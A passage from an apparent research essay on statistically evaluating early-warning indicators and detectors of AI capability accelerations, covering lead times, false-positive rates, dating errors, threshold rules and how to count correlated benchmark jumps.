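The average lead time for tornadoes can be misread in the same way. Forecasters warned of 26% of tornadoes in advance in 1986 and 70% in 2011, but the lead time for those tornadoes showed no significant trend. If it had stayed at 18.8 minutes, the increase in coverage alone would have raised the overall average from about 5 minutes to 13, counting tornadoes without advance warning as zero. In those years, the average lead time for tornadoes warned in advance was about 19 minutes at each of the four lowest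 damage ratings, though forecasters warned of the more damaging ones more often.

In October 2007 the National Weather Service began to calculate lead time for every minute that a tornado is on the ground and average the results. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tornado near Dallas that lasted 16 minutes, with a warning issued seven minutes after touchdown. Its lead time was zero under the old definition and 2.65 minutes under the new one. The tornado's track has 17 one-minute points, counting both ends. The first seven have a lead time of zero, and the other ten have lead times of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 minutes. These add up to 45, and 45/17 is 2.65.

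The new figure makes sense for people further along the tornado's path, who did get some warning. But the figure also depends on how long the tornado lasts. Bewley and colleagues calculate that when a warning precedes a tornado, each extra minute the tornado spends on the ground adds 30 seconds to the average lead. They also found that the agency's public pages still described the old definition, so its warnings looked 12% better than they were by that definition.

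An AI acceleration that builds up over a year would create the same problem. If a scorer averaged over the acceleration's monthly points in this way, an alarm six months after the start would have an average lead of 1.6 months. That alarm may well be useful, since half of the acceleration is still to come, but the scorer should record it as a detection delay of six months and measure lead time only to the start.

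Setting the lead time of late alarms to zero also discards information, because an alarm one week late then looks the same as one that never came. *NWS tornado warnings with zero or negative lead times* examined late warnings separately and found that more isolated tornadoes were less likely to have an advance warning.

### The share of jumps with enough warning

For someone who needs four months to prepare, the share of all jumps that came with at least four months' warning is more useful than the average lead. This share can be calculated without inventing a lead time for the missed jump, which counts as a jump without enough warning.

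| Warning required | Jumps with that much warning | Exact 95% interval | Share expected from blind alarms | Chance that blind alarms do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% | 40% | 0.087 |
| At least 1 month | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% | 33% | 0.045 |
| At least 2 months | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% | 27% | 0.12 |
| At least 3 months | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% | 20% | 0.26 |
| At least 4 months | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% | 13% | 0.13 |
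| At least 5 months | 1 of 5 | 0.5% to 72% | 7% | 0.29 |

The exact method used for the hit rate also gives these intervals. The blind alarms' share falls as the required lead time rises because only the later part of each alarm counts. With a four-month requirement, a jump has to arrive in the last two months of a six-month alarm to count. Across the eight alarms, that makes 16 of the 120 months, or 13%.

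The indicator passes the 5% test in only one row. A proponent who noticed that its shortest lead was one month could set the required lead at one month and report a significant result. The people who would act on the alarm should set the requirement before anyone calculates the leads. If repairing vulnerable software takes four months, the relevant result is that the indicator gave enough warning for two of the five jumps, with a confidence interval from 5% to 85%.

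### Leads that are only partly known

The second column of that table, read from top to bottom, is a *survival curve*. Medical researchers use such curves to show the share of patients still alive after one year, two years and so on. They often know a survival time only in part. If a patient leaves a study after three years, the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long, and they call the survival time *censored*.

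Some lead times are censored, meaning that only a minimum is known. Suppose the record begins with the indicator already in alarm and a jump comes three months later. The lead was at least three months, so the jump can count as a success for any required lead time up to three months, but we don't know whether it would meet a four-month requirement. Leaving the jump out would discard this information, and recording the lead as exactly three months could understate it.

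A missed jump is the opposite case. Its useful warning was shorter than any requirement in the table, so it ranks below the four hits. The five results, from worst to best, are no warning, 1, 2, 4 and 5 months. The median is two months whether the scorer records the missed jump as zero or as any other value below one, but the mean depends on that value. The range from no warning to five months covers the true median with about 94% confidence, compared with 87.5% for the range of the four hits alone.

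Survival methods can also estimate how soon a jump tends to follow an alarm. Here the clock starts at each of the eight alarms, including the false ones. Jumps followed four of the eight within five months, or 50%. Suppose that one of the false alarms was instead still open when the record ended, three months after that alarm began. Counting it as false would keep the figure at 50%, and dropping it would raise the figure to 4/7, or 57%.

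The *Kaplan-Meier* method, the standard way of drawing survival curves, uses the three months for which the scorer watched that alarm. One of the eight alarms was followed by a jump after one month, and one of the remaining seven after two. The open alarm is no longer counted by the fourth month, which leaves five alarms. One of these was followed by a jump in the fourth month, and one of the remaining four in the fifth. The estimated share still without a jump is 7/8 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 45%, so an estimated 55% of alarms are followed by a jump within five months. The method makes better use of incomplete records, but the estimate is still very uncertain because it is based on only four jumps.

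### When the date of the jump is uncertain

The invented jumps so far have had exact dates, which even tornadoes lack. NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes* explains that the time a tornado touched down is typically only an estimate to the nearest minute, and that reporting average lead times to the half-minute implies more accuracy than the data have. In AI, the dating errors can be as long as the lead times. For example, Epoch AI's two dates for the acceleration of 2024 are six months apart.

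An error of two months in the date of a single jump would have these effects on the invented record.

| Recorded lead | If the jump came two months earlier | If the jump came two months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | The alarm came a month too late | 3 months |
| 2 months | 0 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 6 months, just as the alarm expires |
| 5 months | 3 months | 7 months, outside the window |

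In the worst combination, the first two jumps came earlier than recorded and the other two came later, which would leave the indicator with no clear hit.

The t interval already partly accounts for errors that vary at random from jump to jump, because these errors add to the spread of the recorded leads and so widen the interval. Random errors with a standard deviation of two months would be enough to produce all the spread in the four leads, even if every true lead were exactly three months.

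An error that all the jumps share is more dangerous because it shifts the average lead time without changing the spread. For example, *Wastewater-based Epidemiology for COVID-19 Surveillance and Beyond* reports that wastewater's lead over case counts shrank as countries improved their testing and reported cases faster. The cases were dated earlier, but the wastewater signal was no slower. Similarly, *Warning Verification Pitfalls Explained*, from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, warns that a lack of storm reports can inflate lead time.

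A scorer could date a capability jump to when a laboratory finished training the model, when it released the model, or when an outside tester published the results. A later date makes the lead look longer. If the scorer's dates were all two months too late, the true leads would be −1, 0, 2 and 3 months. Their mean would be one month instead of three, and the t interval would run from −1.9 to 3.9 months instead of from 0.1 to 5.9. If the dates were all two months too early, the interval would run from 2.1 to 7.9 months.

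The average lead reflects only part of such an error, because alarms that fall outside the window stop counting as hits and drop out of the average. If the dates were two months too late, the three remaining leads would average 1.7 months, the hit rate would fall, and the share of jumps with at least four months' warning would drop from two in five to none. A scorer should therefore record the earliest and latest plausible dates for each jump before looking at the alarms, then calculate the hit rate and leads for both sets of dates.

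## How well do existing detectors of AI acceleration perform?

Researchers have built several methods for detecting accelerations in AI progress from benchmark scores. These methods detect an acceleration only after it has begun, so they have detection delays and false-positive rates rather than lead times. Detecting a change in its third month is still considerably more useful than detecting it in its twelfth. Researchers can also test these methods on any number of simulated accelerations, which lets them measure error rates that they couldn't measure from five real jumps.

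### From benchmark scores to a slope ratio

The most thoroughly described detector comes from Ho and colleagues. No single benchmark can follow AI progress for long, because early models score near 0% on it and later ones near 100%. They therefore place all models and benchmarks on one scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α_b is 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%.

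Ho and colleagues observe only the scores, so they estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so they fix the scale by setting the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, the capability of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

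The detector mainly uses data from frontier models, those that beat every earlier model when they came out. It fits one straight line up to a breakpoint and another after it, choosing the breakpoint that gives the best fit. It reports an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeds a threshold, which Ho and colleagues set at 2 for real data.

### Error rates on simulated histories

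Ho and colleagues tested how often the detector errs by generating artificial histories in which they knew whether progress had sped up. In the appendix's example, 600 models and 30 benchmarks appear between 2020 and 2030, and the pace of improvement doubles at the start of 2027. Each model has scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the detector uses only scores between 5% and 95%.

When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the detector flagged a doubling of pace within two to three months. By then, capability would be only two to three months ahead of the old trend. Noise had the largest effect on the delay, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made the delay 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter of them did, and the size of the acceleration made little difference.

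If the pace of progress doubles from 0.55 units a year, three months later capability is 0.14 units above the old trend. That gap stands out if the noise in individual models' scores is about 0.05 units, as in the appendix's example, but not if it is 0.2.

The detector also found accelerations in simulated histories where the pace never changed. Its false-positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the observation window. Some of its quick detections must therefore have been luck, since random scatter will also often push the ratio over the threshold early in a real acceleration, before there is enough data to establish the new slope.

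Ho and colleagues don't report what share of accelerations the detector missed. They also don't give the length of the observation windows, so readers can't convert the 38% into false alarms per year. A footnote refers to a detailed false-positive analysis in the appendix, but the appendix doesn't contain one, and the simulation settings there differ from those in the main text.

| Setting | Main text | Appendix |
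|---|---|---|
| Pace after the break, relative to before | 2, 4 or 8 times | 2.5 or 5 times |
| Share of models speeding up in the narrow scenario | 25% | 10% |

The appendix's formula also adds noise to capabilities only before the break. This may be a misprint, but if the simulation did the same, it made accelerations easier to detect than they would be in reality.

The length of the simulated history probably inflates the detector's apparent performance more. In the example, the detector has seven years of steady progress to estimate the old slope. Ho and colleagues' main analysis of real data starts in 2023 and finds a break in April 2024, so it has only about 15 months of data before the break. With the same noise and the same rate of new models, seven years of data would let the detector estimate the earlier slope about 13 times as precisely.

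### What a flag is worth

Suppose that one period in ten contains an acceleration and that the detector never misses one. Out of 100 periods, it flags all 10 accelerations and 38% of the other 90, or about 34. Only 10 of the 44 flags are real, so a flag raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to about 23%. In general, if p is the initial probability, d the share of accelerations detected and f the false-positive rate, the probability after a flag is

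pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

The table shows the result for the three false-positive rates, still assuming perfect detection.

| False-positive rate | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 44% | 88% |
| 38% | 23% | 72% |
| 54% | 17% | 65% |

If the initial probability of an acceleration is 10%, a flag from a detector that catches every acceleration is more likely to be right than wrong only if the false-positive rate is below 11%. If the detector catches only 80% of accelerations and has the average false-positive rate, a flag raises the probability from 10% to 19%. The absence of a flag would then be more informative, since it lowers the probability from 10% to 3.5%.

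Ho and colleagues similarly describe the detector as a monitoring tool for finding possible accelerations to investigate, and say that other evidence should support it. Running it again on a second set of benchmarks would help only to the extent that the two sets produce independent errors.

They varied the size of the acceleration, the noise and the share of models affected, but reported no results for other thresholds. A higher threshold would produce fewer false positives but longer detection delays. Without those results, a laboratory can't tell which threshold suits the cost of its response.

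### The break of April 2024

On real data, the detector found a break in April 2024, when growth in frontier capability rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. This was just below the threshold, so the detector did not report an acceleration. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024. The ratio of 1.95 is weak evidence of acceleration by itself, because more than a third of the simulated histories without a change produced a false positive.

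Epoch AI has since analysed the break on its capabilities index, a rescaled version of the same measure. It fitted two connected lines to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI then resampled the data and refitted the lines 2,000 times. The 90% interval for the ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

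Two lines also score better than a single line on the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. In the resampled data, two lines scored better 90% of the time on the Akaike criterion and about 80% of the time on the Bayesian. These results support a real change of pace, but none of them measures how often a steady trend would produce an apparent break this large. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, object to information criteria for this reason and recommend simulating histories with and without the change and comparing the results.

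The method may also partly explain the April date. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the supposed break. Epoch AI's two lines have to meet, so they can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought both a jump of three points and a steeper slope, the new line would gain 7.1 points a year on the old one. Traced backwards, it would meet the old line about five months before the jump, so a jump in September would appear as a bend in April.

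Epoch AI published the scores, so we can check how soon the break would have shown up. The fits below use only the models released by each date.

| Models released by | Best-fitting break | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | March 2022 | 0.2, a slowdown |
| April 2025 | Spring 2024 | 2.1 |
| December 2025 | April 2024 | 1.85 |

At the end of 2024, after o1's release, the best fit was still a burst of progress in early 2022 followed by slower growth. The acceleration appeared only after two more record-setting models came out in April 2025, a year after the break. A detector with a threshold of 2 would have raised a flag then and withdrawn it by the end of the year. The test favors the detector because Epoch AI used later data to help estimate the early models' scores. The result is also fragile, because only six of the 17 models came before the break and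 the intervals around the earliest scores are more than 25 points wide. Still, the 12-month delay is much longer than the two or three months in the simulations.

A single break may not be the right way to describe an acceleration. Epoch AI's comparison favoured a one-off jump and a steeper trend for reasoning models, but several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted later models well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The three metrics that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in a summary of their work that real accelerations may be more gradual than the single break they simulated. If an acceleration is gradual, it has no clear start from which to measure a detector's delay.

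The estimates may also change with the index. Epoch AI's publication list, *Our latest work*, includes a November 2026 report on moving the index to a Bayesian model. The slopes and dates given here come from the older method.

### Five times the trend

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a much stricter rule in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They wanted a common threshold for when AI systems begin to speed up AI research, and started from the companies' own policies. OpenAI's policy refers to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the rate of progress. Google DeepMind's refers only to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates.

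The resulting rule requires progress at no less than five times the trend rate for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues argue that this matches Anthropic's doubling if the doubling lasts a year. If r is normal progress per year, a year at double the normal pace produces (2r − r) × 1 = r of extra progress, and three months at five times the normal pace produce (5r − r) × 1/4 = r.

The two are equal only in the total amount of extra progress. A company that doubled its pace would never trigger the five-times rule, even if it kept that pace for ten years. According to the website Globaia, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR also cautioned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. If the estimate is right, the rule would miss this acceleration.

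To apply the rule, a scorer takes two frontier models from the same company, released at least three months apart, and divides the gain in capability by the time between them. The scorer then compares this rate with a fixed baseline. If the baseline moved with recent progress, a steady increase in the rate could raise it so far that no model ever exceeded it.

Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read off a graph in Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic calculates its own version of the capabilities index from a different set of benchmarks.

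| Models compared | Gain in points | Days between releases | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

The official figure of 2.66 uses a longer window because Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 gives 3.29, also below five. A shorter window gives more weight to the latest burst of progress, but also to any error in the two scores. If each gain were three points too low, the longer comparison would give 3.2 and the shorter one 4.4.

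The choice of baseline matters even more. The method calls for a trend line through a company's scores, but the calculation uses only two models, released about a year apart. Most of that year falls after April 2024, when progress sped up, according to Epoch AI. Anterola and colleagues would also allow a baseline from 2018 to 2024. If Anthropic's earlier pace was slower by a factor of 1.85, the speedup Epoch AI found, the 2.66 becomes 4.9, almost enough to trigger the rule, and the 3.29 becomes 6.1.

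OpenAI's first reasoning models are a harder test for the rule. On Epoch AI's index, o1-mini scored 8.1 points more than GPT-4o had four months earlier, a pace of 24 points a year. Applying the rule in September 2024 would have required a baseline from OpenAI's earlier models. A line from GPT-4 to GPT-4o rises by 2.2 points a year, which makes o1-mini's pace 11 times the baseline. Starting the line from GPT-3.5 gives a multiple of 5.4, and starting it from InstructGPT, which came out seven weeks before GPT-3.5, gives 2.3. Whether the rule reports an acceleration therefore depends on the choice of one early model, whose score is very uncertain.

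Anterola and colleagues give no false-positive rate, detection rate or delay when they set out the rule. A rough calculation suggests that noise in the newest scores would seldom trigger the rule once the baseline is fixed. At their baseline of 16.4 points a year, a company would normally gain about 4 points in three months and would need to gain more than 20 to cross the threshold. Epoch AI's intervals for the leading models of late 2025 mostly extend two to five points from the estimate.

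Detection would be slow, however. Suppose progress jumps to five times the baseline halfway between two models released four months apart. The average pace is then three times the baseline, so the rule isn't triggered. An acceleration to exactly five times the baseline triggers it only when both models being compared were released after the change, which takes at least three months. Anterola and colleagues add that a company could postpone a release to avoid crossing the threshold, and suggest that outside auditors may need to see capability levels earlier.

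They also point out that the rule measures only past acceleration. Mythos Preview did not produce its own gain, and if a new model speeds up research, the effect will show only in its successors. A fast rise also doesn't establish that AI systems caused it, since a company may have bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether inputs such as training compute rose at the same time, but think that a fast enough rise could justify extra precautions whatever its cause.

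### Error rates for ecological warnings

Ecologists have gone further in measuring the trade-off between missed events and false positives. Boettiger and Hastings simulated chance collapses and showed that selecting histories because they ended in collapse can create warning signs. They also measured how well such signs perform when a collapse really is approaching. The signs are meant to appear before the event, so these error rates are for warnings rather than late detection.

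They simulated a population in a slowly worsening environment and took 40 evenly spaced readings. They fitted two models to the readings, one of a stable population and one of a population heading for collapse, and generated 500 new histories from each. Because they knew which model had produced each history, they could count false alarms and missed collapses at every threshold. They did this for rising variance, a common warning sign, and for a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two models fit a history. They repeated the procedure with two real records, one of water fleas in a laboratory tank and one of ancient temperatures from Antarctic ice.

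| Data | Readings | False positives at 90% detection: variance | False positives at 90% detection: likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 93% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of stable histories that triggered a warning, not shares of warnings that were false. If a detector caught 90% of collapses and had a 49% false positive rate, a warning would raise the probability of collapse from 10% to only 17%.

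The variance signal still performed poorly under a stricter threshold. When Boettiger and Hastings limited false positives to 5%, it detected 25% of the collapses in the simulated population and about 5% in the other two cases, which is no better than chance. The likelihood ratio detected 61%, 34% and 100% in the same three cases. Boettiger and Hastings call even these results a best case, because the simulated collapses followed the same equations that the likelihood method assumes.

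These percentages are weak evidence about AI, where the data and the kind of change are different, but the spread between the rows is more informative. The same indicator had a false-positive rate of 49% on one record and 93% on another, so an error rate measured on one set of simulated histories can't be assumed to hold for a different benchmark or company. A detector of AI acceleration needs a table like this one for each series it monitors.

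*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) reports much better figures for a detector of AI "jolts", periods in which acceleration itself increases. In simulations, the detector found 95% of jolts with a 5% false positive rate when noise was low, and 85% with a 15% false positive rate when noise was high. At the high noise level, a flag would raise a 10% probability to 39%, compared with 23% for Ho and colleagues' detector.

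That comparison makes Orban's detector look better than the evidence supports, because it hasn't been tested on real AI data, as Orban acknowledges. The method estimates the third derivative of capability, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is very sensitive to noise. Calculating it from four evenly spaced readings multiplies the random error of a single reading by about 4.5. Steady exponential growth also has a positive third derivative, so the sign alone can't distinguish it from a jolt. The detector also checks the shape and duration of the rise, but its low error rates may depend on how closely the simulated jolts match the shapes it is designed to detect.

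### Can small training runs supply real jumps?

Researchers choose the shape of a simulated jump, but small neural networks can produce jumps that nobody designed. Some networks memorise their training examples and then, much later in training, abruptly begin to solve new ones, a change known as *grokking*. Language models also show *emergent abilities*, skills that are nearly absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. A researcher could train the same small network hundreds of times, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines its starting values and the order of its training examples. If the jump came at a different moment in each run, the researcher would have hundreds of jumps on which to score an indicator.

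In such an experiment, the researcher could apply the same test to every run, fix the alarm rule using half of the runs, and score it on the rest. The runs without a jump would give a proper false-positive rate. If the indicator signalled 160 of 200 jumps, the 95% interval for its hit rate would run from about 74% to 85%, compared with 28% to 99% for four out of five.

The narrow interval would apply only to further runs of the same network on the same task. Another 200 seeds would give no information about how the indicator behaves when the architecture, data or training method changes. To learn that, the researcher would have to vary the tasks and training methods as well, and report the hit rate for each combination separately.

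Even then, the results would only partly apply to frontier models. In a small run, the jump happens while one network trains under a fixed method, whereas the candidate jumps at the frontier happen between different models, and some followed a change of method, as with reasoning models. Changing the random seed would not turn a network trained the old way into a reasoning model. Researchers can also inspect a small network thousands of times during training, while outsiders usually see a frontier model only at release.

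The results would apply best to a laboratory that wants to know whether a skill will appear during its own training run. The laboratory can measure the same network often, much as in the small experiments, and could train a series of larger networks to see whether the hit rate holds as size increases. An outsider who tracks published benchmark scores could use small runs mainly to discard bad indicators. An indicator that can't predict jumps when the method and test stay fixed and readings are frequent is unlikely to predict them from a dozen or so record-setting models spread over several years.

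## Do jumps in several AI domains count as separate evidence?

A test with reasonable power needs about eight jumps, and AI has produced about five candidates. Counting each benchmark on which scores leapt as a separate jump is an easy way to get more. It would have added six on 20 December 2024 alone, when OpenAI announced its o3 preview.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier score | o3 preview |
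|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 83.3% (o1) | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 78.0% (o1) | 87.7% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | Rating of 1,673 (o1) | Rating of 2,727 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 48.9% (o1) | 71.7% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | About 2% (previous best) | 25.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Visual puzzles | 5% (GPT-4o) | 75.7% |

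The AIME and GPQA figures come from charts that the programmer Simon Willison described during OpenAI's broadcast. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the FrontierMath result and the 22.8-point gain over o1 on SWE-bench Verified. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* gives o3's two programming scores, and *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* gives o1's Codeforces rating. Some comparisons are rough. For example, o3's Codeforces rating came from a vote among an undisclosed number of attempts, while o1 had ten submissions per problem.

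Scores had also risen together three months earlier, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1's gains in programming, mathematics and science. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best score rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 142.7 with o1 in December and 147.1 with the released o3 in April 2025.

These gains probably had a common cause. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months of each other, models began to write out reasoning steps and use more computing power per answer, and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum discussion, includes the objection that the faster trend in METR's task lengths seems to start in February or March 2024, months before o1-preview, and that several models without built-in reasoning are on it. Reasoning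 may be only part of the explanation. Whatever the common cause was, an indicator that moved before the six benchmarks rose should be credited with a single success.

### How many things do benchmarks measure?

Simultaneous jumps on several benchmarks would be a surprising coincidence if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025) tested whether they do, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The sum accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest.

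The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Other analyses find a larger first component. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that one component accounted for 79% of the variation among 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% on a different dataset, but up to three components in that dataset explained more variation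 than they would in random data.

Part of this agreement exists only because newer models are better at nearly everything. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection is 0.73, but Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Because a jump is a departure from the trend, a scorer cares more about whether benchmarks still agree after the trend is removed. Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date could predict. The main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points (95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop). When Zhu merged different settings of the same model, the share before the adjustment rose to 90.2% and the drop grew to 24.1 points. Benchmarks still seem to move together after the adjustment, but the data don't show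 how closely.

Scores on less familiar tests are less strongly correlated. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models a set of cognitive tasks and found that the first component accounted for only 39% of the variation in scores and that there was clearly a second component. This may be because developers have had little reason to train for such tasks.

Burnham describes two possible reasons for the agreement among ordinary benchmarks. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, though Burnham takes Claude's unusual profile as slight evidence for the contingent one. The contingent world is more promising for a retrospective test because a developer could improve one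 skill without the others, producing jumps on different dates. But if developers put all the improvements into one release, the jumps still share a date, and an alarm either precedes them all or misses them all.

### The design effect

Medical researchers have the same problem when they study patients from a limited number of clinics. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, explain that if all patients at a clinic were identical, there would be no point in measuring more than one of them. The *design effect* is the factor by which similarity within groups reduces the effective size of a sample. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it as

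design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of members in each group. For capability jumps, each group is an advance, and its members are the benchmarks that jumped because of it. The correlation r measures how similar the indicator's results are within an advance. It is 1 if the indicator always signals either all of an advance's jumps or none of them, and 0 if its success in signaling one jump has no bearing on its success with the others.

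Suppose r is 0.8 and five advances each show up on six benchmarks, giving 30 apparent jumps. The design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5, so the 30 apparent jumps carry as much information as 30/5 = 6 separate ones. Measuring each advance on a hundred benchmarks instead would raise that number only to 6.2, while a sixth advance measured on six benchmarks would raise it to 7.2.

Ignoring the design effect can make a lucky result look very unlikely to be luck. Suppose each of the five jumps in the invented record appears on six benchmarks on the same date. The indicator that signalled four of the five jumps now has 24 hits in 30. If the 30 were independent, blind alarms with 40% coverage would do this well about once in 108,000 tries. But the six copies of each jump always give the same result, so the correct figure is still one in eleven.

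Some advances affect many more benchmarks than others. AlexNet's jump showed up mainly in one image-labelling contest and AlphaGo's in Go, while reasoning models raised scores on dozens of tests. If 26 of 30 apparent jumps came from reasoning models and the other four each came from a different advance, an indicator that gave warning only of reasoning models would have a hit rate of 87% if each benchmark's jump is counted separately, but 20% if each advance is counted once.

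Using the average group size of six would hide this problem, and the educational guide recommends the average only when group sizes vary little. For a more cautious estimate, it suggests the largest group size, which is 26 here. With r = 0.8, that gives a design effect of 21, so the 30 apparent jumps are equivalent to about 1.4 independent jumps.

### Why five advances cannot settle r

The value of 0.8 for r is an assumption. Studies of benchmark scores can't supply r, because they measure whether models that do well on one test do well on others, while r measures whether an indicator's successes and failures coincide. If one indicator tracks several benchmarks that all jump on the same day, r is exactly 1. It can be lower if each benchmark has its own indicator or if the jumps come on different dates. ARC Prize found that o1 scored only modestly on ARC-AGI despite large gains elsewhere,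 and scores on that test jumped three months later with the o3 preview. An alarm that expired in October 2024 could therefore have signalled the jump in mathematics but missed the one in visual puzzles.

Estimating r requires comparing how much results vary between advances with how much they vary within them, and five advances give little information about the variation between them. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, describe a confidence interval based on the ratio

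F = [1 + (m − 1) × r] / (1 − r)

With an estimated r of 0.8 and six benchmarks (m = 6), F is 5/0.2 = 25. The limits of the interval are (F/q − 1)/(F/q + m − 1), where q is a quantile of the F distribution. With five advances, q is 3.35 for the lower limit and 0.118 for the upper one, so the interval for r runs from 0.52 to 0.97.

| Estimated r | 95% interval for r | Separate jumps that 30 apparent ones are worth | Range for that number |
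|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.77 | 15 | 6 to 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.91 | 8.6 | 5.4 to 17 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 to 0.97 | 6 | 5.1 to 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 to 0.99 | 5.5 | 5.1 to 6.5 |

The intervals are only a rough guide, because the method assumes bell-shaped data and each outcome is either a hit or a miss. If an indicator signalled all 30 apparent jumps, r couldn't be estimated because the outcomes wouldn't vary, yet a proponent would be most eager to report that result as 30 out of 30.

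It is safer to assume r = 1 and count five jumps. If the true value is 0.8, the data are equivalent to six jumps, so the scorer undercounts by one. Assuming r = 0.2 would give 15 jumps, an overcount of nine.

### When the measurements share a source

Jumps can also look separate when several analyses report them but rely on the same measurements. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record up to 12 August 2026 and collected 71 quantitative results from 16 sources. METR's programme for measuring task lengths supplied 52 of them, or 73.2%.

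Costa measured this concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each source's share. The index was 0.542, so the record was about as concentrated as if it had come from 1.85 (1/0.542) equally large sources. An error in METR's tasks or scoring could affect all 52 results.

A change in measurement can make progress seem to accelerate. METR revised its test suite in January 2026, and Costa compared seven systems measured on both versions. A doubling of task length on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Joining the two series without adjusting for this difference would make progress seem to speed up at the join, both in the combined series and in every index that used it.

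Costa also found that only seven of the 62 systems in the audit had both a training compute estimate and a METR task length, so an indicator based on training compute could be compared directly with task lengths on only those seven. The missing data follow a pattern, with 19 of the 27 closed systems lacking a compute estimate and all 35 open-weight systems lacking a METR result.

The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the 62 systems partly because they had the records needed to relate compute to capability, so METR's share could be quite different in a complete catalogue. The 52 results also seem to be two for each of 26 systems, one for the task length completed at 50% reliability and one for the length at 80%. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 58%, still a majority of the sample, and raise the equivalent number of sources to about 2.9.

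### Which jumps are separate?

The jumps in Go and protein structure prediction are better candidates for separate evidence. Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win in January 2016, and its AlphaFold 2 program made its jump in late 2020. The two programs learned from different data, and neither could perform the other's task. A single warning issued in 2015 could not have counted as a correct prediction of both jumps.

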